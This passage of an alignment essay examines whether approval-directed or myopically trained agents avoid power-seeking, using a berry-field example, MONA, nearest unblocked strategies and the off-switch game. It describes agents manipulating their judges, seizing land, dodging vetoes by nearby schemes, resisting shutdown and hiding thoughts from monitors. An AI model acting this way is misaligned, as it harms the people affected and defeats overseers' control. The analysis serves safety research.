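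Shah replied that a judge who saw the agent trying to take over the world to get berries would disapprove, and the agent would stop. Ngo thought a judge who noticed this could just as well lower the reward. He allowed that having to rate every act might force judges to pay closer attention, but he doubted that anyone would accept the huge effort of forecasting the results of every act just for that.

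In the berry example, a judge who recognises a seizure can easily take 20 off the rating. But if the agent describes the seizure as correcting a boundary and the judge believes it, the rating goes back to 9. A judge who hands out rewards can be fooled in the same way. Approval helps here if judges spot theft more reliably by looking at single acts than by looking at results. Shah thinks they do. Ngo suspected that Shah had in mind tasks where people already know what they want done, and expected the advantage to disappear for agents that find strategies nobody has thought of.

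### Whether the equivalence proves too much

Turner objected that the matching, taken alone, would make almost any agent look dangerous. Suppose the judge gives every act a fixed random number between 0 and 1. Ngo's formula supplies a matching reward for these ratings too, so this agent also maximises a reward over the long run. Yet it seizes the field only if seizing it gets the higher number, and the chance of that is one half whether the harvest would be 10 berries or 10 million.

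Turner explained that most reward functions make power-seeking optimal, and every way of behaving is optimal for some reward function, but most ways of behaving don't involve seeking power. An argument that approval leads to power-seeking therefore has to use specific facts about how the judge chooses ratings.

This seems right, and Ngo's full argument supplies such a fact. Ngo assumes that the ratings are good enough to train an agent that can compete with agents trained on results, which random ratings could not do. The formula alone shows only that the form of the feedback doesn't rule out power-seeking. The pressure comes from ratings that track how useful each act is for reaching valuable states.

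Turner also doubted that ordinary approval would add up to a dangerous plan. He compared an agent that maximises a reward for his having a fun day with one that takes the acts he thinks will lead to a fun adventure. He expected the first to take over the world. The second would do so only if his judgments of many separate acts, each made more or less on its own merits, fit together into one dangerous plan. He thought this possible but was not convinced. He did accept that the second agent would pursue some instrumental aims, because he would not approve of acts that broke it.

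Ngo replied that the judgments are not separate, because Turner would base each one on whether the act will lead to a fun adventure. If Turner comes to believe that money makes adventures better, that belief raises his rating of every step towards getting money, so the steps fit together.

In *Possibility of act-based agents*, IssaRice lists a similar defence among Christiano's replies to critics. An approval-directed agent searches over single acts, so it carries out a sequence that ends in tricking the judge only if the judge approves of each act in it. IssaRice also notes that this depends on what counts as a single act. If the agent proposes "plant a crop", the judge looks at a small step, but "put me in charge of the farm" can also be one act and may contain the whole plan.

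Turner then asked why this should lead to power-seeking, since an agent might manipulate its judge without gaining control of anything else. Ngo answered that gaining power often helps an agent reach states the judge values, so a judge who rates acts by how much they contribute to those states will reward acts that gain power. The judge could penalise power gained without permission, but so could a reward if the people who set it were equally good at noticing such behaviour. Turner thought this last point was probably their real disagreement. He later realised he had been thinking of agents that think myopically, while Ngo meant agents trained myopically.

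### Demski's test: how errors spread

Demski concluded from the exchange that it isn't very meaningful to sort training methods by whether they add up rewards over time. A far-sighted agent that wants approval might build equipment to help it fool the judge later, whereas an approval-directed agent gets no approval for building it. But if developers train a third agent, step by step, to copy the far-sighted one, it will build the equipment too, even though its training is myopic by the usual definition.

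He argued that, to be a useful idea, "myopic training" should mean training in which small errors in the feedback are unlikely to cause huge errors in the results. This definition turns Shah's claim into a requirement that a particular method may or may not meet.

His example was a judge called HCH, an imagined arrangement in which a person answers a question with the help of copies of himself, who can each consult further copies. Random errors in the ratings do little harm if they are independent from one question to the next, but if one mistaken conclusion about what people value affects many other answers, the result can be as bad as with ordinary long-run rewards.

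In the berry example, if the judge overrates one act by 10 and is right about everything else, the agent may make one bad choice. Now suppose the judge rates acts by forecasting their results and overestimates the value of owning a full barn by 10. It then overrates the act that fills the barn by 9. If it expects the agent to carry on until the barn is full, it also overrates the act before that by 8.1 and the one before that by 7.29, so one mistake about a result consistently pushes the agent toward that result at every step.

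Ngo had made a related point to Shah. An approval function may look slightly wrong because only a few of its ratings are off, but an error in the process that produces the ratings can affect many of them. By Demski's test, then, a judge who forecasts outcomes gives the agent much less protection than the word "myopic" suggests. Demski left open how to define myopic training so that it would pass his test.

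### Judges who wait to see the results

If consequences are hard to forecast, the judge could wait to see them. Suppose an agent sends an email, and nobody can tell whether it was good until the reply arrives. Under long-run rewards, the judge can give 0 for the email and a high reward when a good reply comes in, and the training method credits the email. Myopic training would not credit the email for that later reward. Shah suggested that the judge could watch the whole sequence of actions before rating each one, which Ngo called semi-myopia. The agent is still trained on one action at a time, but the ratings now depend on what really happened.

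Letting the judge look at consequences removes much of the handicap and also much of the protection. Suppose the agent's first $n$ actions manipulate the judge into believing that the resulting situation is wonderful. If the judge rates the actions only afterwards, all $n$ get high ratings and training reinforces them all, just as it would if an ordinary agent received one big reward at the end. The judge also now gives an actual verdict rather than one fixed in advance, so the agent's earlier actions can influence it.

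Ngo argues that stopping the agent before it has taken $n$ actions doesn't solve the problem either. He imagined an AI system that writes bestselling novels but is allowed to write only one paragraph at a time, too little to manipulate anyone. It plans a novel that contains propaganda for AI and submits the opening paragraph. The judge has to predict the rest of the book to rate the paragraph. If the prediction is detailed enough, the judge in effect reads the propaganda, is swayed by it a little, and rates the opening slightly higher. Training then reinforces planning manipulative books, even though the system has written only one harmless paragraph.

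A judge might predict that there will be propaganda without predicting its content. Ngo replied that the judge then couldn't tell whether the propaganda helps the novel sell. He also compared the novel with a rocket. To approve of a particular bolt months before launch, a judge has to predict the finished rocket in great detail. Ngo thought engineering usually needs more precision than persuasion does, so a forecast good enough to guide building a rocket would probably be good enough to reproduce the manipulation.

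This step is weaker than the berry argument because it requires the judge in Ngo's story to be persuaded by the text merely by imagining it. A judge can know that a speech would persuade an audience without being persuaded by it. The berry argument requires no manipulation, since the agent seizes the field because an undeceived judge, who wants berries, correctly foresees the harvest.

### Whether training would find such plans

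Filan (2025) put Ngo's argument about the novel to David Lindner of Google DeepMind, who worked on MONA, a method that combines myopic training with far-sighted approval. Lindner granted that the best possible policy under such training might still manipulate the judge through a long plan. He thought training was much less likely to produce such a policy, because it improves an agent through small changes to its current behavior, and the early steps of a manipulative plan would usually look strange to a human judge. Turner had similarly distinguished what the best policies for some feedback would do from what training on that feedback would probably produce.

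Filan wasn't sure that small changes are safe. In an example he admitted was unrealistic, an AI system that designs chemicals accidentally finds one that makes people slightly woozy and content. The judge imagines taking it, foresees giving a thumbs-up in that state, and foolishly counts this in the chemical's favour. The system gets a little more approval, and then a little more for a stronger version, even though nobody started with a manipulative plan. Lindner had no answer to this example, but he said that in it the reward for results was leaking into the approval.

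According to Filan, the danger depends on how much the judge foresees. A judge who doesn't notice that a plan will pay off gives it no extra credit. A judge who foresees both the payoff and the bad way it comes about disapproves. The danger arises when the judge foresees the payoff but not how the agent will get it. Lindner thought this last case was the least likely of the three, though he agreed that a prediction market could produce it if some traders knew that a plan would score well and the price reflected only the score.

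Filan's other example is closer to the worries about power. An AI system proposes to set up a company or a program and give it a target. The judge may correctly believe that the target will be met but not know how. Approving the proposal then means approving whatever methods it uses to meet the target. Lindner agreed that designers have to avoid this kind of approval but said he had no general method for doing so. The case looks less exotic than the chemical example, because people often delegate work when they can check the result more easily than the method.

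Approval becomes more like reward as it follows real results more closely. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) describes a range from approval based on the overseer's own predictions to approval based on results the agent has achieved. When approval is based on achieved results, the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning. Filan notes that the same thing happens if the approval is the optimal value function of the real reward.

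### Can a judge rate acts without forecasting outcomes?

Shah and Ngo agreed that their main disagreement was over whether people can give useful approval without estimating how good an act's consequences will be. Shah said that most of the time people follow habits and rules of thumb, and predict consequences only when they meet something new. For example, most people reject killing one person to save five with the organs, and he doubted that they usually reach that judgment by comparing outcomes. Ngo thought people naturally judge by outcomes, and that rewards suit them because they can reward a good result and leave the agent to find out which steps led to it.

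For example, the developers of AlphaGo, the Go program that defeated the champion Lee Sedol, needed only a simple rule for who had won. To train it by approval, they would have needed a judge who understood the advantages of each move, and Ngo guessed that this would have delayed the program by years or decades. To answer him convincingly, someone would need to find a way to supervise such a task to a superhuman level without valuing outcomes. Perhaps a judge could learn to recognize good steps of reasoning and reward them without considering their consequences, though Ngo thought this would be very hard.

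Filan, who follows computer Go closely, thinks that people can recognise good choices they couldn't have come up with themselves. Strong players didn't dismiss AlphaGo's move 37 when they saw it, although they wouldn't have played it. Some of the new openings that later programs found looked bad to people until they followed the game about ten moves further. This gives some hope that approval could train an agent to perform better than its judge. But following a game ten moves further is forecasting, so the openings support Ngo's view of how a judge recognises good choices.

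Shah's own answer was to make the judge more capable than the agent. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue in front of a person, who can oversee each system with the other's help. The agent could then surpass every human and still know less than its judge. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* sets a similar requirement: to rate an AI system's acts well enough, the judge must know everything the system knows, but doesn't need to know more. If one of two boxes contains a diamond, the judge needs only the system's evidence about which box it is in, not the long reflection that would settle the question.

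Sharing evidence doesn't help if the judge can't understand the proposal. In *act based approval directed agents for ida skeptics*, Byrnes gives the example of a system that is supposed to invent futuristic nanotechnology and considers exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances".

A judge who knows more gives more accurate ratings, but those ratings still depend on outcomes. The judge in the diamond example still prefers a box because it probably has a diamond in it. Ngo pointed out that he too had mostly been considering judges more intelligent than their agents, and he thought the answer would depend on how such a judge works internally.

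Shah's organ case suggests that the answer may differ between ruling out acts and choosing among the rest. People can reject the killing even though they know it would save five others. The berry judge can deduct 20 for a seizure without forecasting anything. But neither judgment helps anyone choose a bolt for a rocket, or decide whether to borrow the neighbour's field or rent a larger one. For those choices, the judge needs some idea of what will follow, and a larger harvest will usually count in favour of more land.

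## Whether a judge who rejects power-seeking holds the pressure back

The berry judge who takes 20 off the rating for seizing a neighbour's field still counts the harvest, so the penalty stops the agent only when the harvest is small enough. If a field yields $H$ berries at the next step, seizing it scores $0.9H-20$, while picking berries scores 3. The agent therefore leaves a field alone if it yields 10 berries, but seizes it if it yields more than about 25.6.

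A veto removes the act from the list before the judge compares the options, so no harvest can outweigh the veto. Suppose the first neighbour refuses to lend the field, and a second neighbour has a field that would yield 40 berries. The agent also finds an unforeseen scheme. It can lawfully buy the rights to the stream that waters the first neighbour's land and divert the water to its own plot. This yields nothing now and 8 berries at the next step, and it leaves the first neighbour with nothing.

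| Act | Rating by forecast berries | With 20 off for seizure | With a veto on seizure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the berries | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Seize the field that yields 10 | 9 | −11 | ruled out |
| Seize the field that yields 40 | 36 | 16 | ruled out |
| Divert the stream | 7.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 |

The agent seizes the larger field under the penalty. Under the veto, it diverts the stream instead, because $0.9\times8=7.2$ is greater than 3. A deduction of more than 4.2 for diverting the stream would have prevented this, but this judge objects only to seizure.

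### Why an absolute ban is hard to use

Even if the judge knows exactly what to forbid, a veto causes problems when the agent is unsure whether its action is forbidden. Suppose there is a one-in-10,000 chance that some berries belong to the neighbour. If taking the neighbour's berries is infinitely bad, so is a one-in-10,000 chance of taking them, and the agent can't pick any berries. It might survey the boundary again and again to lower the chance, so the ban would give it a reason to gather instruments and information.

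The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes the same problem with a ban on lying in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* Such a ban could leave an AI system obsessed with lowering the probability that anything it does counts as a lie. Two absolute bans can also conflict and leave no permitted act, unless doing nothing is always permitted. And people sometimes want an AI to break a rule when the stakes are high enough, though Carlsmith finds this much less clear for a rule against killing everyone and taking over the world. His best guess is that such rules should carry a large but finite weight, enough to outweigh the gains from power but not so much that the agent becomes too cautious to be useful.

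One way to soften a veto is to apply it only above some level of risk. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, suggests a version that uses hypothetical approval. The agent estimates the probability $q$ that people would judge an act morally non-catastrophic. It can then penalize the act by multiplying its utility by $q$ or $q^2$, or veto the act if $q$ is below some threshold.

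If an act is worth 9 and $q=0.2$, multiplying its value by $q$ gives 1.8, and multiplying by $q^2$ gives 0.36. Both are below the 3 for picking berries, which nobody objects to. If the act is worth 90, the results are 18 and 3.6, so the agent goes ahead under either rule. A threshold of 0.9 for $q$ excludes the act whatever it is worth, but allows an act with $q=0.91$, even though there is a 9% chance that people would judge it catastrophic. Thorstad offers these rules as examples of simple fixes that anyone predicting catastrophe would need to rule out, and he grants that there is much to say in reply.

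### The nearest unblocked strategy

Diverting the stream is an example of what alignment researchers call a nearest unblocked strategy. When designers forbid the option an agent likes best, the agent may turn to the most similar option that the ban doesn't cover. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* illustrates this with an AI whose goal is human happiness. It begins by telling jokes and taking out the rubbish. As it grows more capable, it plans to give people heroin, and its programmers penalise that. It switches to cocaine, and they penalise that and other listed drugs. They then block, in turn, its plans to research a drug that isn't on the list, build a separate machine to give the injections, pay people to give them, and advertise heroin. The AI goes back to taking out the rubbish. Later, when the programmers can no longer edit it against its will, it notices that it could alter people's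 brains to produce opiates.

The AI never incurs the penalty of 100 because it avoids each penalty by doing something slightly different, so the story would go the same way if every penalty were infinite. A comment under *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* mentions a real case involving Eurisko, Douglas Lenat's program, which found strategies for a naval wargame. Several times, after a rule change blocked one of its strategies, Eurisko found a new one close to it.

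Arbital gives three conditions under which to expect the problem. First, the agent searches for whatever meets some standard, so if one option is blocked, it may find a similar one that meets the standard equally well. Second, there are too many options for anyone to list. In noughts and crosses, a designer who bans the centre square can check that no other square serves the same purpose, but nobody can check every chemical that might work like heroin. Third, the agent has no complete account of what people value. Even the single word "poisonous" covers an extremely complicated set of molecules. An agent with a complete account of value would only need to be told to avoid bad ways of reaching the goal.

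A hypothetical judge might help with the third condition. Arthur asks what Hugh would think of each act as it comes up, so Hugh doesn't have to list forbidden acts in advance. If Hugh understood what diverting the stream would do to the neighbour, he could object even if he had never considered that act before. This is Shah's reply to Ngo again, and it requires Hugh to notice the harm rather than only check acts against a list, and Arthur to predict Hugh correctly.

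Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to argue that advanced AI could be catastrophic, discussed this under the Arbital page. Christiano thought it unlikely that anyone would build a system that maximises something and relies on penalties to rule out the bad solutions, because this "looks totally doomed". Yudkowsky suspected that their real disagreement was about whether advanced agents will maximise anything over a rich set of options. He bet that approval-directed agents would do so once someone worked out their design in more detail. In Christiano's own description, Arthur does take the action with the highest expected rating. The danger this brings depends on how closely Hugh's ratings follow results and how often he misjudges acts that bring large gains.

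### Motives that apply to acts

Carlsmith argues that a refusal can be somewhat wrong and still keep people safe. He is responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that current methods will produce AI systems with a messy mix of strange drives, and that the world such a system most wants would be almost worthless to people. Carlsmith accepts that a powerful agent can bring about such a world by pursuing a slightly mistaken long-term goal as hard as it can. But he thinks safety can rest mainly on motives about particular kinds of action, such as an unwillingness to lie or to resist shutdown.

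He compares recognising a cat in an unfamiliar photograph with creating the most cat-like image possible. A program with a slightly odd idea of cats may recognise them well but do badly at creating the image, because that means searching for whatever scores highest on the odd idea. In his view, refusing bad acts is more like recognising cats. An honest person rules out dishonest acts and chooses among the rest on other grounds, rather than looking for the most honest act available.

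Suppose one AI cares about honesty and another about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs in some unusual cases. The second AI may still refuse to lie in the cases that matter, just as two trustworthy, honest people can disagree about far-fetched examples. Carlsmith sees no particular reason why the most schmonest act possible would involve taking over the world, even if the AI searched for that act. Taking over helps with many long-term goals, but it doesn't generally make an act more honest or more schmonest.

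The comparison with cats leaves out the pressure that comes from searching for the best result. An agent that looks for the largest harvest among the acts its judge allows is likely to find acts that the judge wrongly allows, because harmful shortcuts often increase the harvest. An ordinary set of photographs isn't selected in a way that favours images mistaken for cats. Carlsmith concedes in a note that small errors in a motive are a serious problem if the motive has to hold back a separate drive towards results. He thinks the danger is smaller if the agent pursues results only because someone instructed it to, since a fault in how it follows instructions may also make it worse at pursuing results.

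He also concedes that the agent may build a second agent that lacks its scruples, and that its understanding of the world may change so much that its old idea of lying no longer applies as before. The nearest unblocked strategy is a particular worry when an agent has many easy ways to take over. In that case, he notes, the standard argument would predict that even an agent with ideal human virtues would find a virtuous way to take over, provided it also cared somewhat about long-term results.

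Carlsmith therefore wants people to limit an AI's opportunities as well as shape its motives. Whether an agent seeks power depends on how much it wants what power would bring, how content it is with its best permitted option, how strongly it objects to the available routes to power, and how much it fears a failed attempt. Even a slight wish for power is enough if taking over has no downside for the agent, but moderate objections may outweigh that wish if the routes are few and risky. This makes him more hopeful about systems of middling ability, but he still calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human systems turning down power when their motives are strange.

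Writers have argued that a slightly wrong long-term goal leads to disaster, but he says he hasn't seen a similar argument that slightly wrong standards for acts would probably lead to catastrophic power-seeking. The stream scheme is a small example of how that could happen, but it doesn't show that such cases are typical.

### Planning for the sake of a virtue

Some useful AI systems will have to plan for distant results whatever they refuse to do. Carlsmith suggests that they could do this as part of a larger aim that isn't itself a result, such as acting well. A virtuous person might work tirelessly to save children's lives because acting well requires it. Carlsmith calls such planning "constitutively instrumental". Her work to save the children is part of acting well, which is her final aim, rather than a step towards some later result.

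He would like AI systems to follow instructions in this spirit. Such a system checks whether an act follows its instructions, rather than trying to follow as many as possible over its lifetime. Someone with a rule against lying may refuse to lie today even if this will lead her to tell five lies later. The system likewise shuts down when told to, though it will follow no instructions after that. Arthur could plant a field in the same way, planning for the harvest as long as Hugh would rate this highly. If Hugh would rather he stopped, the harvest gives him no reason to continue, though it would if the harvest were his final aim.

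Critics of virtue ethics sometimes complain that a person like this doesn't care about the children for their own sake. Carlsmith thinks this could be an advantage in an AI, since an agent that doesn't value a result for its own sake may give it up more easily.

Yudkowsky makes a more technical objection, arguing that powerful agents will act as if they maximise one consistent utility function, because agents that don't can end up paying for nothing. For example, an agent might pay to swap one item for a second, then for a third, and then for the first again. Carlsmith replies that an agent that cares today about not lying today, and tomorrow about not lying tomorrow, can still have consistent preferences at each moment. Some patterns of choice over time may still leave it worse off, but how much worse matters. He notes that charm and energy seem to matter more to people's success than immunity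 to clever sequences of bets.

A reader's objection in a comment under the essay seems harder to answer. An AI planning to complete a task will probably see an operator who might say "stop" as an obstacle, even if it took on the task only to follow instructions. The reader thinks many human scruples hold because people want to think well of themselves, whereas ordinary training will direct an AI's main planning at results and leave its scruples as an outer layer. A capable AI whose thoughts are monitored by another system may find disobedient thoughts that the monitor can't interpret.

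The objection applies if the part of the system that plans the harvest is given only the goal of a large harvest. That part then has a reason to prevent interruptions, whatever larger aim led the system to start planning. The reason disappears if the larger aim also governs each step of the planning. Christiano hoped that approval could govern Arthur's internal steps this way, but neither he nor Carlsmith has shown how to build such a system.

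### Plans and the way an agent picks them

Some writers think the danger comes from the task, whatever the agent's motives. In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), Rob Bensinger imagines picking a plan at random, weighted by length, from all the plans anyone could write down that would achieve some superhumanly ambitious aim, such as inventing a fast computer emulation of a whole human brain. He thinks carrying out the plan would very probably kill everyone, because such a task usually requires enough knowledge and technology to do many other dangerous things, and because a plan is more likely to succeed if it also gathers resources and removes threats.

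Turner replies that Bensinger's claim is about most plans that achieve a hard goal, whereas instrumental convergence is about most goals. Turner argues that both claims depend on how an agent selects plans. An agent could draw plans at random, weighted by length, but one that hates lying will select differently. The world determines how much success an agent gives up by refusing dangerous plans, but whether it accepts that loss depends on the agent.

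One commenter answered Turner with an example from physics. Two equal containers of gas share an open sliding door. Anyone who closes the door will almost certainly fail to trap more than 55% of the particles on one side, because very few arrangements of the particles are that uneven. A device that tracked the particles and moved the door at the right moments could do it, but the number of even arrangements is still a good first explanation of why people fail. Similarly, the number of dangerous plans might explain why real attempts go wrong, even though a careful agent could avoid them. Turner conceded that how an agent selects plans matters more for some tasks than for others, depending on how much less successful the safe plans are.

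The two views are compatible once we consider how reliable the judge has to be. Suppose 10,000 plans would achieve some hard goal and only 100 of them are safe. A judge who approves every safe plan and vetoes 98% of the dangerous ones still approves 198 dangerous plans, so about two thirds of the approved plans are dangerous. If half of the 10,000 were safe, the same judge would approve 5,000 safe plans and 100 dangerous ones, so only about 2% of the approved plans would be dangerous. Turner is therefore right that selection matters, but if Bensinger is right about hard goals, the judge must make very few mistakes.

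### What the power-seeking theorems leave open

Several mathematical results seem to show that agents will seek power whatever their motives, but Thorstad argues that the leading theorems don't show an agent would pursue it so far that humanity permanently loses control.

One comes from a 2015 model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, in which an agent moves resources between regions of a universe. Suppose the best and worst states of a region differ by at most $c$ in the agent's utility. If the agent can gain more than $c$ elsewhere by using the region's resources, every optimal strategy takes resources from it. Here $c$ plays the same role as the berry judge's penalty of 20. Thorstad points out that designers could make the agent care a great deal about the region where people live. They could also try to give it constraints that it won't break for gains elsewhere.

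Another argument comes from a 2021 paper by Turner and colleagues. In one of its examples, an agent can enter either of two rooms, each with several further states, or shut down and stay shut down. The paper's theorem implies that entering a room is better than shutting down for most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states, because the rooms leave more options open. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent only counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that going there is better for most shufflings. If a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland is much the same as shutdown, we can't learn much about what it will do by counting states. If it would go to Dreamland, designers have an easy way to keep it harmless.

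Thorstad also objects to treating an agent's values as if they had been shuffled. A person might help an old lady, insult her, mug her or murder her. Most ways of shuffling moral values among these acts favour something other than helping, but that doesn't give us reason to expect a reasonably decent person to harm her. Hugh's ratings aren't shuffled either. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* makes a related point about two well-known stories in which training produces an AI that takes over. Both stories assume that the AI comes to care about outcomes in every context, including outcomes after a training episode ends, and that it then plans to bring them about.

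These criticisms weaken the presumption that any capable agent will seek power, but the neighbour is still at risk. The stream scheme can arise whatever is true of most goals or agents, as long as the judge wants berries, objects to seizure and fails to see anything wrong with the scheme.

### How much the judge has to see

A veto can fail if the judge looks at one act at a time. Suppose the judge rejects any act with more than a 1% chance of ruining the neighbour, and the agent plans ten acts, each with an independent 0.9% chance of doing so. The judge allows every act, but the chance that at least one of them ruins the neighbour is $1-0.991^{10}$, or about 8.6%. A judge who applied the same limit to the whole plan would reject it.

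An agent forbidden to seize the field could still cause the harm by building a second agent and telling it only to increase the harvest. Carlsmith thinks a good enough rule against dangerous behaviour would cover building such an agent, but a judge can apply that rule only by forecasting what the second agent will do. A forecast made for this purpose can only rule an act out, whereas a forecast of a larger harvest raises the rating of an act that gains power.

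Unfamiliar schemes need a different remedy, because the judge may see the whole plan and still not recognise the harm. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* considers whether an AI could infer very different restrictions from enough examples, such as a rule against imprisoning small children, without simply learning to manipulate people, but leaves the question open. Arbital recommends having the agent choose only from kinds of strategy that people have approved, instead of from everything they haven't banned. A judge who followed this advice would not let the agent divert the stream, even without recognising the harm, because nobody had approved anything like it.

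The agent would then go back to picking berries for 3. It would do the same if it invented a new kind of trellis that also yielded 8 berries at the next step but harmed nobody. The trellis and the stream both score 7.2, so a judge who can't tell which one ruins the neighbour must refuse both or risk allowing the harmful one.

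## The pressure to find out what an idealised judge would say

A judge who can't tell the harmless trellis from the stream scheme could probably do so after a year of study. No real judge has a year for each proposal, but a designer can give a hypothetical judge as much time as the judge needs. The agent then has to work out what the judge would conclude without seeing the findings from that year. It might survey the stream, model the neighbour's soil or learn more about how the judge thinks. These all take time, data and computing power, even though none of them changes the verdict.

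### Goals defined by an imagined deliberation

Bostrom named a family of proposals that rely on such judges "indirect normativity", and discussed it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Indirect normativity* defines this as an approach in which designers describe how to identify an AI's values instead of listing them. For example, they might specify the values as whatever a rational agent would value under idealised conditions.

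Yudkowsky (2004) made an early proposal of this kind in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. In one sense Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this want Fred's volition. Humanity's coherent extrapolated volition is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be and had grown up further together, wherever their wishes would then agree.

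In the boxes example, the AI only has to know where the diamond is, but for harder questions it has to know much more. Yudkowsky asks what Fred would want the code of a friendly AI to look like if Fred were a hunter-gatherer who had never heard of computers. To answer, the AI has to predict how years of education would change Fred, and Yudkowsky suggests that it might start from a complete readout of his brain.

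Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to define such a goal exactly. He imagined a computer emulation of a human placed in a hypothetical environment with enormous resources and left to think. The AI's utility function is whatever the emulated person finally decides on. As far as Christiano knew, this was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences, though he didn't consider it an adequate solution.

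Nobody is meant to run this deliberation, but its result is fixed whether or not anyone works it out, like the digits of pi. Christiano hoped that an AI as intelligent as people could still reason about the result, perhaps by noticing that it can watch people or ask them questions. Its evidence about an abstract calculation would then come from people's behaviour, letters and brains.

A commenter described a way for the AI to influence even this calculation. The people in the imagined deliberation might predict how the AI would behave under each goal they could give it. The AI would then have a reason to be the kind of agent whose predicted behaviour leads them to choose an easy goal. As with the two conspiring oracles, this influence works through prediction, so a diagram of ordinary causes would not show it. Another commenter replied that the deliberation should take no input from the AI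 and should not run a copy of it.

Even if that precaution works, the deliberation produces a goal about the world. In *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano suggests that maximising the expected value of $U(w)$, where $w$ is the resulting world, might be a useful principle for organising a system. He finds it unclear whether maximising a function of the act would be a satisfactory alternative. Suppose the imagined person decides that the best world has as many healthy forests as possible. The AI then needs land, money and time, and it has a reason to avoid being switched off before the trees are planted, just as it would if a programmer had given it that goal directly.

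In Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky later recommended saving his own proposal for a project's second advanced AI at the earliest. He describes it as an open-ended mission that an AI would carry out on its own, which is harder to make safe than a limited task.

### What the answer is worth

The example of the sleeping user shows how much an agent can gain by learning a verdict. Suppose that after long reflection she would either want the nine o'clock seat (option A) or realise that she doesn't want the job and would rather stay at home (option B). The assistant assigns the two equal probability. The right choice scores 10 and the wrong one scores 0.

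If the assistant chooses now, it can expect $0.5\times10=5$. If it learns the answer first, it gets 10. The general formula for the value of perfect information is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_a J(a)\big]-\max_a\mathbb{E}[J(a)]=10-5=5.$$

The assistant should therefore be willing to give up as many as 5 points to learn what she would say. It could read her diary, go through her messages to friends or rent computers to build a detailed model of her. A source that is right only 80% of the time raises the expected score to 8, so it is worth at most 3 points.

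The pressure weakens as the assistant becomes more confident. If it is 99% confident of A, choosing now is worth 9.9, and certainty would add only 0.1. But the value of an answer grows with the number of choices that depend on it. If the same answer settles 1,000 choices of this size, it is worth up to 5,000 at even odds, and still 100 when the assistant is 99% confident. An assistant that books one trip therefore has little reason to rent a data centre to find the answer, though an agent that will use the answer to run a whole economy may have reason to build several.

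The agent wants an accurate answer only if it treats the verdict as a fixed fact to be discovered. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) considers agents that take on new values as information comes in, and describes them as selecting those values. Suppose the assistant will adopt whichever goal the user names when asked, and staying at home is easier to arrange. It may then word the question so that she says she would rather stay at home. An assistant that treats her reply as evidence about a fixed verdict gains nothing from a leading question, because it knows the wording produced the reply.

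### Which agents have a reason to look

Whether an agent has this reason to investigate depends on how it uses the ratings. Suppose the assistant has two turns. It can choose A or B on the first turn, or read the diary on the first and make the right choice on the second. The judge sees no merit in reading a diary for its own sake.

| First move | Rating of the first move alone | Ratings added over both turns | First move rated by its forecast result | The same, with 6 off for reading the diary |
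|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose A or B now | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Read the diary, then choose | 0 | 10 | 10 | 4 |

An agent that takes the act it expects to be rated highest at each moment chooses now, because choosing earns 5 and reading the diary earns 0. It uses what it already knows about the judge, but it has no reason to prepare for its next act, because that act's rating doesn't count towards its current choice. Christiano's Arthur chooses in this way. An agent that adds up its ratings over time reads the diary first, because that lets it earn 10 on the second turn.

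The one-step agent also reads the diary if the judge rates acts by their consequences, as Christiano advises Hugh to do. The judge can then lower the rating for the intrusion, and a deduction of 6 is enough here to stop both this agent and the one that adds up ratings. An agent that aims at the world a judge would rate highest has the same reason to investigate, but it counts the intrusion only to the extent that the judge would rate a world lower because of it.

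So a fixed verdict creates pressure to investigate only when later approval counts, when outcomes count, or when the judge approves of investigating. Arthur is designed so that later approval doesn't count. He escapes the pressure completely only if the part of him that predicts Hugh doesn't pursue accuracy as a goal of its own, and Christiano worried that it might.

### Deferring to someone who knows

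Sometimes the agent's best source of information is the person who can switch it off, and the value of that information gives the agent a reason to leave the switch alone. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that aims to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off. Being off has a value of 0.

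Suppose the plan is worth +10 or −6 with equal chance. Acting at once is worth $0.5\times10-0.5\times6=2$. A human who knows which it is will allow the good plan and stop the bad one, so waiting is worth $0.5\times10+0.5\times0=5$. The robot therefore gains 3 by letting her keep the ability to switch it off.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a general version of this. If $U_a$ is the value of the plan and the human decides rationally, the gain from waiting over the robot's next best option is

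$$\Delta=\min\{\mathbb{E}[U_a\mid U_a>0]\Pr(U_a>0),\ \mathbb{E}[-U_a\mid U_a<0]\Pr(U_a<0)\}.$$

In the example, this is the smaller of 5 and 3. The gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad. The robot would get no such benefit from a switch that lightning might trip, because lightning doesn't strike more often when the plan is bad.

Once the robot knows the plan is worth 10, acting and waiting are both worth 10, so it gains nothing by deferring. Even a small chance of human error then makes waiting worse than acting. Suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability $\varepsilon$, whether the plan is good or bad. If the plan is equally likely to be either, waiting is worth $5-8\varepsilon$, and the robot defers as long as the human errs less than 37.5% of the time. If the robot is 99% sure the plan is good, it defers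 only if she errs less than about 0.6% of the time.

Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch.

For a robot whose beliefs about the plan follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive

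$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\dot\pi]-|\mu|\Pr(C).$$

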